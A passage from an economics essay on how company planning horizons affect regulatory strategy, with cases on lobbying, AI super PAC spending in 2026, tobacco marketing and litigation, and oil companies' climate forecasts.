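| Limit only proposed: lobby | 9.6 | 20.5 |
| Limit already law: redesign | 13.9 | 29.5 |
| Limit already law: lobby | 1.9 | 4.1 |

While the limit is only a proposal, the impatient company does nothing, because neither saving covers the cost of 10. The patient company would profit from either response, but it profits more from lobbying. It wouldn't do both, because once lobbying has halved the chance of the limit, redesigning is worth only 8.2. The neighbors are better off beside the impatient company, because they then get the limit half the time, rather than a quarter of the time with the patient one.

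Once the limit is law, both companies redesign instead of lobbying. If lobbying against the proposal cost more than about 14, the patient company would redesign at that stage too.

Delay works differently. Pushing a certain refit back from year ten to year fifteen saves the impatient company 14.6 and the patient one only 7.7, so a longer horizon makes it more valuable to kill a rule but less valuable to postpone it. This holds only when complying is a one-time expense. If the rule costs money every year, a delay avoids several years of costs, and the patient company values that more. (Some companies have a further option, which is to do more of the harmful thing before the rule arrives, as when an oil producer pumps faster ahead of a carbon tax.)

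### Companies that prepared

DuPont prepared for regulation of another of its products, the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans, which damage the ozone layer. *There's Money in the Air* (1997), by James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, describes how DuPont looked for substitutes in the 1970s, cut the work back around 1980, when new rules had come to seem unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, as governments moved towards the treaty that limited CFCs. These shifts seem to reflect how likely regulation looked more than any change in how far ahead DuPont planned.

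Companies sometimes cut pollution before a rule takes effect for reasons other than preparing for it. A 1990 law required American power plants to reduce their sulfur dioxide emissions from 1995, and emissions were falling before then. But Denny Ellerman and Juan-Pablo Montero (1998) traced most of the fall up to 1993 to cheaper rail freight, which let plants in the Midwest buy low-sulfur coal from the West.

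There is better evidence that companies redirect their research. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre (2016) compared companies covered by the European Union's carbon market with similar companies outside it, and found that the market raised low-carbon patenting by as much as 10%. Permits to emit were almost worthless by 2007, so some of these companies were probably preparing for a stricter market later.

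Many companies also use an internal carbon price, a charge that they apply to their own carbon dioxide emissions. It is usually a shadow price, which nobody pays but planners add to the projected costs of a new plant. Less often, the company charges its departments a real fee. In 2020, 853 companies told the disclosure organization CDP that they used an internal price, and 1,159 more said they planned to within two years. Nearly half of the world's 500 largest companies either used one or planned to. The median price was $25 a ton.

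That is well below most estimates of what a ton of carbon dioxide costs society, including the EPA's 2023 estimate of about $190. A low price makes sense if the company is forecasting what governments will charge it, and would be a mistake only if the company meant to count the damage from its emissions.

A shadow price changes an investment decision only if the project was already close to failing. Suppose a planned plant would emit 100,000 tons a year and earn $10 million. A shadow price of $25 a ton would take $2.5 million off the projected profit, and the company would still build the plant. At $190 a ton, the charge would be $19 million, which is more than the plant would earn, so the company wouldn't build it.

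Evidence on what companies do is limited, because those that adopt an internal carbon price may have already intended to cut emissions. Kenneth Gillingham, Stefano Carattini and Daniel Esty (2017) describe a trial at Yale University in which buildings that faced a real charge of $40 a ton for their carbon emissions used less energy than buildings that didn't. The trial shows how people run a building when carbon costs them money, but not how that cost affects which factories a company builds.

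### Stigler and regulatory capture

All of these companies treated the rule as more or less fixed. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries seldom do. The state can ban or require things and take or give money, so every industry has reason to want its help. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new major airline to launch since it was created in 1938.

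A company can have more at stake in a rule than any one person who would benefit from it. Suppose a rule would cost one company $10 million and save a million people $20 each. The public would gain twice what the company would lose, but few people would take a day off work to fight for $20, while the company could profitably spend millions to block the rule.

Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. An essay in ProMarket argues that he overstated his case. Pollution rules fit his theory poorly, since polluters usually fight them. But an industry that can't prevent a rule may still get the version it prefers, as when DuPont helped shape the Toxic Substances Control Act.

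### How much does lobbying change?

In 2009 the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped the country's greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It never reached a vote in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. That was about 14% of all recorded lobbying spending at the time.

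Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) estimated the effect of this money. They used share prices to work out how much each listed company stood to gain or lose from the bill, and compared those stakes with the companies' lobbying records. emLab, the research group where Meng led the project, reports that companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. According to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*, lobbying on both sides together lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%.

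The expected cost to society was about $60 billion. Meng and Rode got this figure by multiplying the 13 percentage points by $467 billion. Skeptical Science's *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds* describes the $467 billion as an earlier estimate of the climate damage that the bill would have prevented. The 13 points come from a model of how lobbying affects votes, so they are less certain than the spending figures. On these estimates, the bill would have had a 45% chance of failing even without lobbying.

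Most lobbying changes far less than this. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2015) followed 538 energy policies through the US Congress of 2007 and 2008, and 45 of them became law. When energy companies lobbied on a policy, their spending changed its chance of passing by an average of only 0.05 percentage points.

Lobbying still paid well. Kang (2015), in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, estimates that an average policy was worth more than $500 million to each group of companies, so moving its odds by even a tenth of a percentage point was worth $500,000. The coal industry and its allies spent about $290,000 on each policy they lobbied over. Companies made a net gain of between $1.37 and $1.52 for every dollar they spent. Kang adds that the policies were worth over $400 billion in total to the major oil companies, which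 spent $160 million.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Kang's average covers hundreds of mostly obscure proposals, while Waxman–Markey was one of the largest lobbying fights on record. Kang also found that opposing a policy worked much better than supporting it. Spending $3 million on unopposed lobbying could lower a policy's chance of enactment by about 1.2 percentage points, or raise it by only 0.05. That gap depends on how the model represents lobbying and may disappear under other assumptions, but Meng and Rode's result also suggests that opposition is more effective.

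There are good reasons to expect a company that foresees regulation to try to shape it. A proposal has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and opponents can stop it at any of these stages. They can also argue that the consequences are too uncertain, as tobacco companies did about the science of smoking.

The small average effect Kang found probably understates companies' influence, because it covers only policies that lawmakers had introduced in Congress. If a lawmaker drops an idea because an industry is sure to fight it, the idea never becomes a bill and isn't counted.

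Lobbying can also make a company less patient. Grotteria found in *Follow the Money* that investors earn an extra 6–8% a year on the shares of companies that lobby heavily, as compensation for the risk that political fortunes will change. Raising money therefore costs those companies more, and they have less incentive to invest in research. Much of this lobbying aims to win government contracts, so the effect may be smaller for a company that lobbies against a pollution rule.

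### What AI companies spent on the 2026 elections

AI companies are making this choice now, while most of the rules that might bind them are still proposals. AI super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the American elections of November 2026, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, gives a broader total in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) of over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, including gifts to groups that don't disclose their donors.

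Much of the money went to two rival networks. The larger, Leading the Future, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). At its launch, its leaders said they would oppose people who wanted to "erect a patchwork of regulation." Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, the two investors' firm, had earlier supported a ten-year ban on states passing their own AI rules.

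The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its advocacy arm, Public First Action, supports export controls on AI chips and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). The AI company Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million on the condition that none of it is used to elect candidates. Anthropic (2026) says it wants governments to require safety tests and independent evaluations, fine companies that break the rules, and eventually have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First's super PACs, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

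Citing a New York Times report, Anastasakos (2026) writes in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* that Meta put $65 million into four super PACs but took back $25 million before the election.

The spending achieved little in close races. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting a Senate candidate whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline," and she lost too. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency super PACs in competitive races backed losers. In October, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics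 was clearly not working.

The donations may still have been a reasonable bet. Campaign Legal Center put OpenAI's value at close to $1 trillion. If a strict law would reduce that by 1%, or $10 billion, Leading the Future's initial funding of roughly $100 million would pay for itself by making the law one percentage point less likely. The money can also influence lawmakers without winning elections. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs, and lawmakers can fear that money before anyone spends it. But that fear should fade as a super PAC loses more races, and a campaign that irritates voters could make a strict law more likely.

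### Companies that inform lawmakers or ask for rules

In a review of the research, Bombardini and Trebbi define lobbying as influence through information as well as through resources such as campaign contributions. A legislator who wants to limit a chemical needs to know what it does, what could replace it and what the replacement would cost, and the manufacturer usually knows the most about this. Without that information, lawmakers might pass a rule that costs a great deal and prevents little harm.

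The advice is more trustworthy when lawmakers also hear from people with the opposite interest. In Kang's data, energy companies lobbied on both sides of 167 policies, and about a fifth of their efforts cancelled out. But these were disputes between businesses, such as coal and wind companies. According to Skeptical Science, Robert Brulle (2018) found that fossil fuel, transport and utility companies spent far more on climate lobbying than environmental groups and renewable energy companies did.

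Some companies ask for regulation. General Electric, which stood to gain from the Waxman–Markey bill, was among the biggest spenders on lobbying over it. DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs in 1986, when it was well placed to sell the substitutes. The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between such companies and moral campaigners "bootleggers and Baptists," because Baptists supported closing bars on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported it so they could sell illegal liquor.

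A rule can reduce harm and burden a company's rivals at the same time. The economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of American drug regulation, which requires costly proof that a medicine is safe and effective (summarized in Conversable Economist, 2022). Large companies can afford this far more easily than small ones. Anthropic's proposals might work similarly, since a company with billions in revenue can pay for outside evaluations that a new competitor might struggle to afford. The proposals would also bind Anthropic. Its motive matters less to other people than whether the evaluations would catch dangerous models. Leading the Future is also asking for a rule, because a weak national law that overrides state laws could suit AI developers better than no national law.

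### When is a rule a fixed limit?

A company treats a rule as fixed when changing it would cost more than obeying it. Small companies are usually in that position. In Kang's data, the top tenth of energy companies and trade associations did 76% of the sector's lobbying, while the typical company or association spent $160,000 over two years. A small refinery that expects a new limit may have little choice but to prepare, unless its trade association lobbies against the limit.

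Whether a large company prepares for a rule or tries to shape it depends a lot on whether the rule has passed. The obstacles that help companies stop a proposal also make it hard to repeal once it is law, because a company that wants it repealed has to win at every stage. A company that plans far ahead therefore has most reason to spend on opposing it before the vote, when it can still avoid decades of costs. If the law leaves the details to an agency, companies can keep lobbying after it passes, over those details or over how many inspectors the agency can hire. They have less to influence if the law itself sets the limits and dates and requires monitors that report automatically.

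Governments can also pay companies to stop fighting regulation. Meng and Rode suggest giving some free permits to the companies whose opposition would do most to defeat a climate bill. Those companies would still have a reason to pollute less, because they could sell any permits they didn't use. Taxpayers would bear the cost, because the government could have sold those permits instead.

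## What did long-range planning do in the tobacco industry?

DuPont saved money by polluting, but the pollution didn't bring it more customers. Nicotine keeps a cigarette company's customers coming back, and someone who starts smoking this year will quite likely still be buying cigarettes in ten years. A company that gives more weight to those later sales has more reason to recruit new smokers, even if it makes very little from them at first.

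### Why a patient seller recruits more smokers

*An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (Becker, Grossman and Murphy, 1994) tested whether people smoke more today if cigarettes were cheap in the past or will be cheap in the future. The results tended to support both. Past prices matter because cheap cigarettes help form a habit, and future prices matter to anyone who expects to keep the habit. Smokers also responded almost twice as much to a price change in the long run as in the short run. *Firm behavior in a market with addiction* (Showalter, 1999) examined the seller's side, using American data from 1957 to 1989.

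Suppose that at the normal price 100 people start smoking, and the company makes a profit of 3 on each of them now. If it cuts the price, 200 people start, but it makes only 1 on each. Ten years later half of each group still smokes, and the company makes 4 on each remaining smoker. Leaving out all the other years, the totals in today's money are:

| | Profit now | Profit in ten years | Total at 10% | Total at 2% |
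|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal price | 300 | 200 | 377 | 464 |
| Low price | 200 | 400 | 354 | 528 |

The patient company cuts its price and ends up with twice as many long-term smokers as the impatient company, which keeps its price up. A company cuts its price if its discount rate is below about 7%.

Anything that makes smokers less likely to stay would weaken this incentive. If only a quarter of them still smoked after ten years, even the patient company would keep its price up. An expected lawsuit could also deter it from cutting the price. The cut makes the patient company 64 better off, so the company wouldn't make it if it expected to pay more than about 116 in damages thirty years from now, or 2.3 for each of the 50 extra long-term smokers.

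Cigarette companies seem to hold prices down to attract and keep smokers. In *Curbing Habit Formation*, Pareschi and Lopez (2023) studied Uruguay using sales records from about 100 stores and repeated interviews with about 1,300 people. They estimate that smokers would pay nearly twice the average price for any cigarette, and more than three times the average for their usual one. A company that planned only for the current year would have charged these smokers more than the companies did. The companies also occasionally sold new products at cost. A year after a new rule forced Philip Morris to withdraw some varieties of Marlboro, the company brought back light cigarettes at strikingly low prices.

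Pareschi and Lopez also simulated a cap on nicotine. Companies would invest less in winning new smokers because they could expect to keep them for less time. This drop in investment would add to the direct effect of the cap. Uncertainty about future regulation could discourage recruitment in a similar way. The effect of plain packaging is less predictable. It weakens brand loyalty, but that makes it easier to launch new products, which can increase smoking.

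### Planning for the next generation of smokers

In a 1974 presentation, planners at R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, called people aged 14 to 24 "tomorrow's cigarette business." They expected this group to account for a key share of sales for at least the next 25 years. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids excerpts the presentation in *Tobacco Company Quotes on Marketing to Kids* (2026).

Ten years later Diane Burrows, a researcher at Reynolds, wrote that "younger adult smokers are the only source of replacement smokers." Older smokers quit or die, and she noted that no more than 5% of smokers start after age 24. She asked executives for an unusually strong commitment of people and money, because most of the extra sales might not come until several years after the spending. Critics of short-termism usually complain that companies won't make investments like this.

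In a 1989 paper on Camel, Reynolds explained why a new smoker's value "compounds over time." Of the people whose first regular brand in the mid-1970s was Marlboro, 41% still smoked it, and smokers smoked 30% more cigarettes a day at 35 than at 18. OxyRomandie's *Key tobacco industry documents related to youth smoking* reproduces the figures. If both applied to the same people, 100 beginners would still be buying a little over half as many Marlboros about fifteen years later as at the start.

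In a 1982 memo described in SourceWatch's *NBER Models of Price Sensitivity by Age/Sex*, Burrows had also warned that losing teenagers and younger adults to higher prices mattered more in the long term because it meant "drying up the supply of new smokers."

Reynolds said that critics were misreading the 1984 report. A spokeswoman said it defined young adults as people aged 18 to 24 and never suggested marketing to anyone younger, The Spokesman-Review reported. A chart in the report gave the median starting age for male smokers as just under 17. Another defense appears in a 1973 Reynolds memo, whose author wrote that the company shouldn't persuade anyone to start smoking, but should offer its brands to young people who would become smokers anyway.

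This account, in which Reynolds was only competing with Philip Morris for a fixed number of new smokers, probably explains much of what Reynolds did, since so many of the documents are about Marlboro's success. But Burrows also warned that the whole industry would decline if younger adults turned away from smoking, and a company with that worry has a reason to want more smokers as well as a larger share of them.

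### The decision to contest the science

In 1953, as people became worried about smoking and cancer, the presidents of five cigarette companies met to plan a response and hired a public relations firm. They agreed that no company would present its cigarettes as less risky than another's. On January 4, 1954, they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. For more than forty years, the industry kept saying that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer and that more research was needed.

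This account comes from *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), in which the D.C. Circuit largely upheld a 2006 judgment against the tobacco companies. The trial judge, Gladys Kessler, heard nine months of evidence, including almost 14,000 exhibits. She found that the companies knew smoking caused disease while they denied it in public, and that they designed cigarettes to create and sustain addiction. They also falsely denied marketing to young people, she found, and suppressed research and documents, partly to limit what they might have to pay in lawsuits.

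Concern for their reputations didn't stop the companies from harming smokers, even though smokers were their own customers, because the diseases took decades to appear and addiction made it hard to quit. The 1953 agreement made things worse, since a smoker worried about cancer couldn't learn from one company's advertising that another's cigarettes were more dangerous.

A cigarette company that plans far ahead has a selfish reason to want a safer product, because it loses sales when smokers die early. Lifelong smokers lose about ten years of life on average. If a smoker brings in the same profit every year for fifty years, ten more years of sales would add about 11% to the present value of that profit at a discount rate of 2%, but only about 0.5% at 10%. So a longer horizon might have led a company to spend more on safety.

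There is little sign that long-range planning led tobacco companies to do less harm. In United States v. Philip Morris, Judge Gladys Kessler concluded that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately held back feasible, less hazardous designs. But they sold low-tar cigarettes as a healthier choice while knowing that smokers make up for the missing nicotine by inhaling more deeply or smoking more. This reassurance helped the companies keep some customers who might otherwise have quit.

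The executives who met in 1953 may have been thinking mostly about that year's sales, but contesting the science also made the companies less likely to pay damages and delayed any they would have to pay. Between 1954 and the early 1990s, smokers and their families brought more than 800 claims, and the companies paid no damages.

### Do smokers accept the risk?

According to a Cato Institute article, if smokers understand the danger and smoke anyway, the harm to their own health isn't an externality, because they chose it. Informed, forward-looking people will smoke only if they think the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy showed that addiction doesn't by itself rule this out, though a smoker also has to consider how today's cigarette commits her to smoking later. Evidence that people respond to future cigarette prices gives this view some support.

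The economist Kip Viscusi found that people tend to overestimate the danger of smoking. In one survey, Americans estimated on average that 43 of every 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. Viscusi put the true number at between 5 and 10.

Someone can know that smoking is dangerous and still be wrong about how long she will smoke. According to a 1998 court document quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the industry had studies of young smokers with many references to people who at first believed they couldn't become addicted and later found, to their regret, that they were. About two-thirds of American smokers say they want to quit. The argument that smokers make an informed choice is stronger for someone who starts at 30 than for someone who started at 15 while the companies were denying that nicotine was addictive.

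Viscusi also estimated that smoking saves the public money. Smokers have higher medical bills, but they die earlier and so collect less in pensions and need less nursing home care. At a discount rate of 3%, he put the net saving at roughly 30 cents a pack, not counting cigarette taxes. This is a serious objection to the claim that smokers burden taxpayers, but it doesn't measure how much harm smoking does, because early deaths count as savings.

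Frank Sloan and colleagues (2004) estimated that smoking costs nearly $40 a pack in total for someone who smokes at 24. The smoker bears about $33 of that, her family more than $5, and everyone else less than $1.50. Whether most of this cost is an externality therefore depends on whether the smoker really chose to bear the $33.

### Who paid for the 1998 settlement?

In the 1990s American states began suing to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers. The companies' usual defense was that smokers had chosen the risk, but the plaintiffs were now states, not smokers. Four states settled separately. In November 1998 the four largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46.

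The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years, and to keep paying for as long as they sold cigarettes. They gave up billboards, cartoon characters and most sponsorship, closed their joint research and lobbying bodies, and funded a new foundation to campaign against youth smoking. In return, the states dropped their claims for past and future health care costs.

Each company's payments depend on how many cigarettes it sells now, not on how many it sold when today's patients started smoking. The settlement therefore works like a tax, because the company owes the states more for each extra pack it sells, and it adds that payment to the price. If it owed a fixed sum instead, it would have no reason to change its price, because the price that earned the most before would still earn the most.

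The payments came to about 44 cents a pack. The leading companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents on the day they signed, and by more than a dollar in total over the next few years. They may have faced less competition, since the states passed laws that made it harder for companies outside the agreement to undercut them, as Stigler would have expected. They may also have had less reason to keep prices low if they expected to recruit fewer young smokers.

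Suppose a pack cost $2 before the settlement and earned its maker 50 cents in profit. If a 10% price rise cuts sales by 4%, a common estimate, adding 44 cents to the price would cut them by about 9%. For every dollar the company paid the states, its owners would lose only about 11 cents, and smokers would pay the rest through higher prices. If smokers respond twice as strongly in the long run, the owners would lose about 24 cents.

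F in the decision rule counts only what the company itself loses. People who smoked after 1998 paid most of the $206 billion, so the payment deterred the companies much less than losing that amount themselves would have. Those smokers were poorer than average. The shareholders who had collected dividends in the 1960s didn't have to give anything back.

The states also came to depend on cigarette sales, and several sold bonds backed by their future settlement payments. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion appeal bond before it could challenge a verdict over light cigarettes. More than thirty state attorneys general asked for a smaller bond, because the company might have stopped paying their states if it went bankrupt.

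The finance professor Jeremy Siegel calculated that long-term shareholders in Philip Morris earned 19.75% a year from 1957 to 2003. That was the highest return of any surviving company from the original S&P 500 index, which returned 10.85%. Siegel attributes this partly to investors' fear of lawsuits, which kept the shares cheap and let people who reinvested their dividends buy more of them. On that view, some of the return rewarded shareholders for taking a legal risk that turned out better than investors had feared.

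Kessler's judgment in 2006 cost the companies even less. The government had wanted them to surrender past profits, but an appeals court had ruled during the trial that courts can use the racketeering law only to prevent future violations. According to FindLaw, tobacco shares hit new highs after the decision. Kessler did order the companies to publish statements correcting their earlier claims, but after years of appeals, these didn't run in newspapers and on television until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

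### Why did smoking fall?

About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, 24% in 1998 and 11% in 2023. More than half of that fall came before the 1998 settlement, so the settlement can't be the main reason.

Higher prices probably explain much of the fall in cigarette sales just after the 1998 settlement. Between 1998 and 2003, the settlement and state taxes raised cigarette prices by roughly half after inflation, and sales fell by about 14%. The usual estimate of how smokers respond to prices implies a fall of about 15%. But sales were already declining before 1998, so some of the smokers who quit would have done so anyway.

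Smoking bans themselves reduce smoking. Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz (2002) reviewed 26 studies of smoke-free workplaces and found that the share of workers who smoked was 3.8 percentage points lower under a complete ban. Those who still smoked had about three fewer cigarettes a day. Part of the difference may exist because employers that chose a ban early differed from other employers.

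Advertising limits seem to work only if they are broad. Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka (2000) compared 22 rich countries and estimated that a comprehensive ban cuts smoking by about 6%, while a partial ban does little because companies move the money elsewhere. After giving up billboards in 1998, American cigarette companies more than doubled their marketing budget within five years, to about $15 billion, and spent most of it on discounts. Discounts make sense for an addictive product, since they can win over young smokers who would not pay full price. In 2022, companies still spent over $8 billion on tobacco marketing in the United States, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Targeting Young People*.

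The effect of litigation is the hardest to separate from the other causes, because litigation worked largely by raising prices and restricting advertising. Money from litigation also paid for the foundation's "truth" campaign, which told teenagers how the industry had misled people. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) credited the campaign with about 22% of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002.

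### Canada ties the bill to profits

In 2015 a Quebec court ordered three subsidiaries of British American Tobacco, Philip Morris International and Japan Tobacco to pay smokers more than C$15 billion. After losing an appeal in 2019, the subsidiaries sought protection from their creditors. An Ontario judge approved a settlement of C$32.5 billion in March 2025. The provinces and territories, which had claimed more than C$500 billion, receive about three-quarters of the money.

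Unlike the American states, Canadian governments will collect most of their money as a share of the companies' future profits. In theory, this is harder to pass on to smokers. The price that earned a company the most profit before the settlement still does when it keeps only part of that profit, so the settlement gives it no reason to charge more. Shareholders should therefore bear more of the cost. But the settlement also discourages smoking less than a charge on each pack would. Like the American states, the provinces now have a financial interest in continued cigarette sales.

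The agreement leaves out profits from newer products such as vapes and nicotine pouches. A company keeps more of what it earns from these, so it has a reason to move its customers away from cigarettes, but also to sell the new products to people who don't smoke.

### Are nicotine pouches harm reduction or recruitment?

Nicotine pouches sit under the lip, and heated tobacco devices warm tobacco without burning it. Smoke causes most of the harm from cigarettes, so smokers who switch completely to pouches almost certainly reduce their risk. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized the sale of 20 Zyn pouch products after judging that the benefit to adult smokers outweighed the risks, including those to young people. In Japan, cigarette sales fell by more than a third between 2015 and 2019, as heated tobacco became popular.

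Philip Morris International, which owns the nicotine pouch brand Zyn, doesn't sell cigarettes in the United States, so it loses no cigarette sales there when a smoker switches to pouches. Altria sells Marlboro there, so when one of its smokers switches to its pouches, the new sales replace cigarette sales. Both companies gain if someone who has never used nicotine takes up their pouches and keeps using them for decades.

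In the Monitoring the Future survey, the share of American 12th graders who had used a nicotine pouch in the past year rose from about 3% in 2023 to 6% in 2024. Some of those teenagers might otherwise have smoked or vaped.

If a pouch does 5% of the harm of a cigarette, one smoker who switches completely prevents as much harm as 19 new users cause, so pouches could reduce harm overall even if most of their users had never smoked. But if smokers use pouches only where they can't smoke, and keep smoking elsewhere, there is little benefit to offset the harm to new users. Sales figures can't distinguish these cases, because a can earns the company the same profit whether the buyer has quit smoking, still smokes, or is a 17-year-old who has never smoked.

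## What did accurate climate forecasts change at the oil companies?

Burning oil warms the climate for everyone, including people who have never owned a car, whereas smoking mostly harms the people who buy cigarettes. Much of the damage from oil also comes decades after the company sold the fuel. Exxon's scientists predicted this warming well, so the company's record shows what a company does when its forecasts of harm are good.

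### How good were Exxon's forecasts?

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers for forecasts of the world's temperature. They found 16, from between 1977 and 2003, in seven internal memos and five papers. Twelve came from models that the company's scientists had built or run themselves, usually with academic colleagues, and the rest came from other researchers. (Exxon became ExxonMobil when it merged with Mobil in 1999.)

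They compared each forecast with the temperatures measured between its publication and 2019. Ten of the 16 forecasts matched the actual rate of warming within the margin of error. Even a good climate model can miss if it starts from a bad guess about how much carbon dioxide people will emit. After they adjusted for that, 12 matched.

Each forecast also got a skill score, where 100% means a perfect match and 0% means the forecast did no better than assuming the temperature would never change. Predicting 0.25°C of warming per decade when the true figure was 0.20°C would score about 75%. The 16 forecasts averaged 67%, and those from the company's own models averaged 72%. In an earlier review, 18 forecasts by academic and government scientists averaged 69%.

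The company's scientists also expected the human effect on temperature to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. The UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that scientists had detected it.

These scores were calculated in hindsight. Nobody at Exxon in 1982 could be sure which forecasts would turn out right, and the earliest, from 1977, predicted too much warming. Supran and Oreskes have also given expert advice in some lawsuits against oil companies, though other researchers can check their scores against public documents and temperature records.

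ExxonMobil's spokesman, Todd Spitler, said that those who talk about how "Exxon Knew" are "wrong in their conclusions," and that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists. Michigan Public (2023) noted that Spitler made this statement before the study was published and didn't address its specifics. He also told Scientific American that the company's climate research had led to nearly 150 papers, including more than 50 peer-reviewed ones that it had made public.

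This is a better defense than DuPont had, because DuPont kept its PFOA findings from regulators, while governments could read much of Exxon's research. But Exxon's executives contradicted that research in public. A 1988 internal memo proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2015 Rex Tillerson, then chief executive, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Supran and colleagues point out that Exxon's own 1982 forecast implied a difference of 1.3°C.

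Predicting the temperature also isn't the same as predicting what the company will have to pay, which is what matters in the decision rule.

### Shell's planners imagine a lawsuit

Shell researchers Jacobs, Griffiths and colleagues (1988), in a confidential company report called *The Greenhouse Effect*, expected carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to double by the third quarter of the 21st century if trends continued. They said this could warm the world by 1.3–3.3°C, and that other gases could add to the warming. They attributed 4% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from combustion to fuels sold by Shell. They warned that it could be too late for effective countermeasures by the time anyone detected the warming, but they didn't think the problem called for immediate remedies.

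They also recognized that a country that cut its emissions would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with the rest of the world, so it had little incentive to act alone. They thought the energy industry should help to develop policies but not "take the main burden," because only governments could ultimately deal with the problem and fuel users had an important role. For Shell, they listed possible new laws, changes in demand for its products, and business opportunities in forestry, seeds and alternative fuels.

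Ten years later Shell's planners wrote a scenario in which a series of violent storms hits the US east coast in 2010 (Shell, 1998). Environmental groups then bring a class action against the government and fossil fuel companies for ignoring what scientists, "including their own," had said for years. Young consumers turn against the companies as an earlier generation had turned against tobacco. The scenario was one of two meant to help Shell prepare for different futures, and wasn't a prediction. But in 2025 American homeowners did bring a class action, *Kennedy v. Exxon Mobil Corp*, blaming oil companies' deception for extreme weather and the rising cost of home insurance.

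Shell's public position was less hostile to climate policy than Exxon's, though still cautious. According to Inside Climate News' *Shell Knew Fossil Fuels Created Climate Change Risks Back in 1980s*, Shell argued in a 1995 management brief that going beyond "no regrets" measures, those worth taking anyway, could be premature. Shell belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed the Kyoto Protocol on cutting emissions, but left because Shell supported the protocol's targets.

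### Higher platforms, same emissions

Oil companies used the forecasts when designing their own equipment. In the 1990s, Mobil, Shell and Exxon's Canadian subsidiary, Imperial Oil, were developing the Sable gas field off Nova Scotia. In 1996, Mobil's engineers allowed for a 0.5-meter rise in the water level over the project's 25-year life, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big oil companies united to fight regulations* (2015). In 1997, Mobil ran a newspaper advertisement calling the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action."

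Ken Croasdale, an ice researcher at Imperial Oil, told engineers in 1991 that any major project lasting 30 or 40 years would need to assess the effects of warming, The New York Review of Books reports. His team studied how a warmer Arctic would affect Exxon's business. According to the Los Angeles Times (2015), the team found that warming could only lower the cost of exploring and developing oil fields in the Beaufort Sea, but that higher seas and bigger waves could damage platforms, artificial islands and processing plants. Elsewhere, companies raised the decks of offshore platforms, protected pipelines from coastal erosion, and designed roads and helipads for thawing ground.

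The industry says there was no contradiction. According to the Los Angeles Times, it says companies were protecting themselves against misguided regulation while allowing for the possibility that the climate predictions were right. It is reasonable to design a platform for conditions that may not occur. But the same reasoning supports cutting emissions before the science is certain, and the companies argued for waiting to make those cuts.

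A company has good financial reasons to treat protecting its platforms differently from cutting its emissions. Suppose rising seas would do $10 million of damage to one of Shell's platforms, and raising the deck would prevent it for $5 million. If Shell instead halved the emissions from all the fuel it sold, the world's emissions would fall by about 2%, which would prevent roughly $200,000 of the damage at most. Planning further ahead makes both savings count for more today, but raising the deck remains the only good investment of the two. The higher deck also protects the crew and makes a spill less likely, but it doesn't protect people who live on low-lying coasts.

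### Would a patient owner leave oil in the ground?

A longer horizon might also help because oil left in the ground can be sold later, so a patient owner might pump more slowly. Harold Hotelling worked out the theory in *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* (1931).

Suppose an owner can pump a barrel now for a profit of $40, or wait ten years and make $60. The table shows what waiting is worth today with no tax, and with an expected carbon tax that will take $20 of the later profit.

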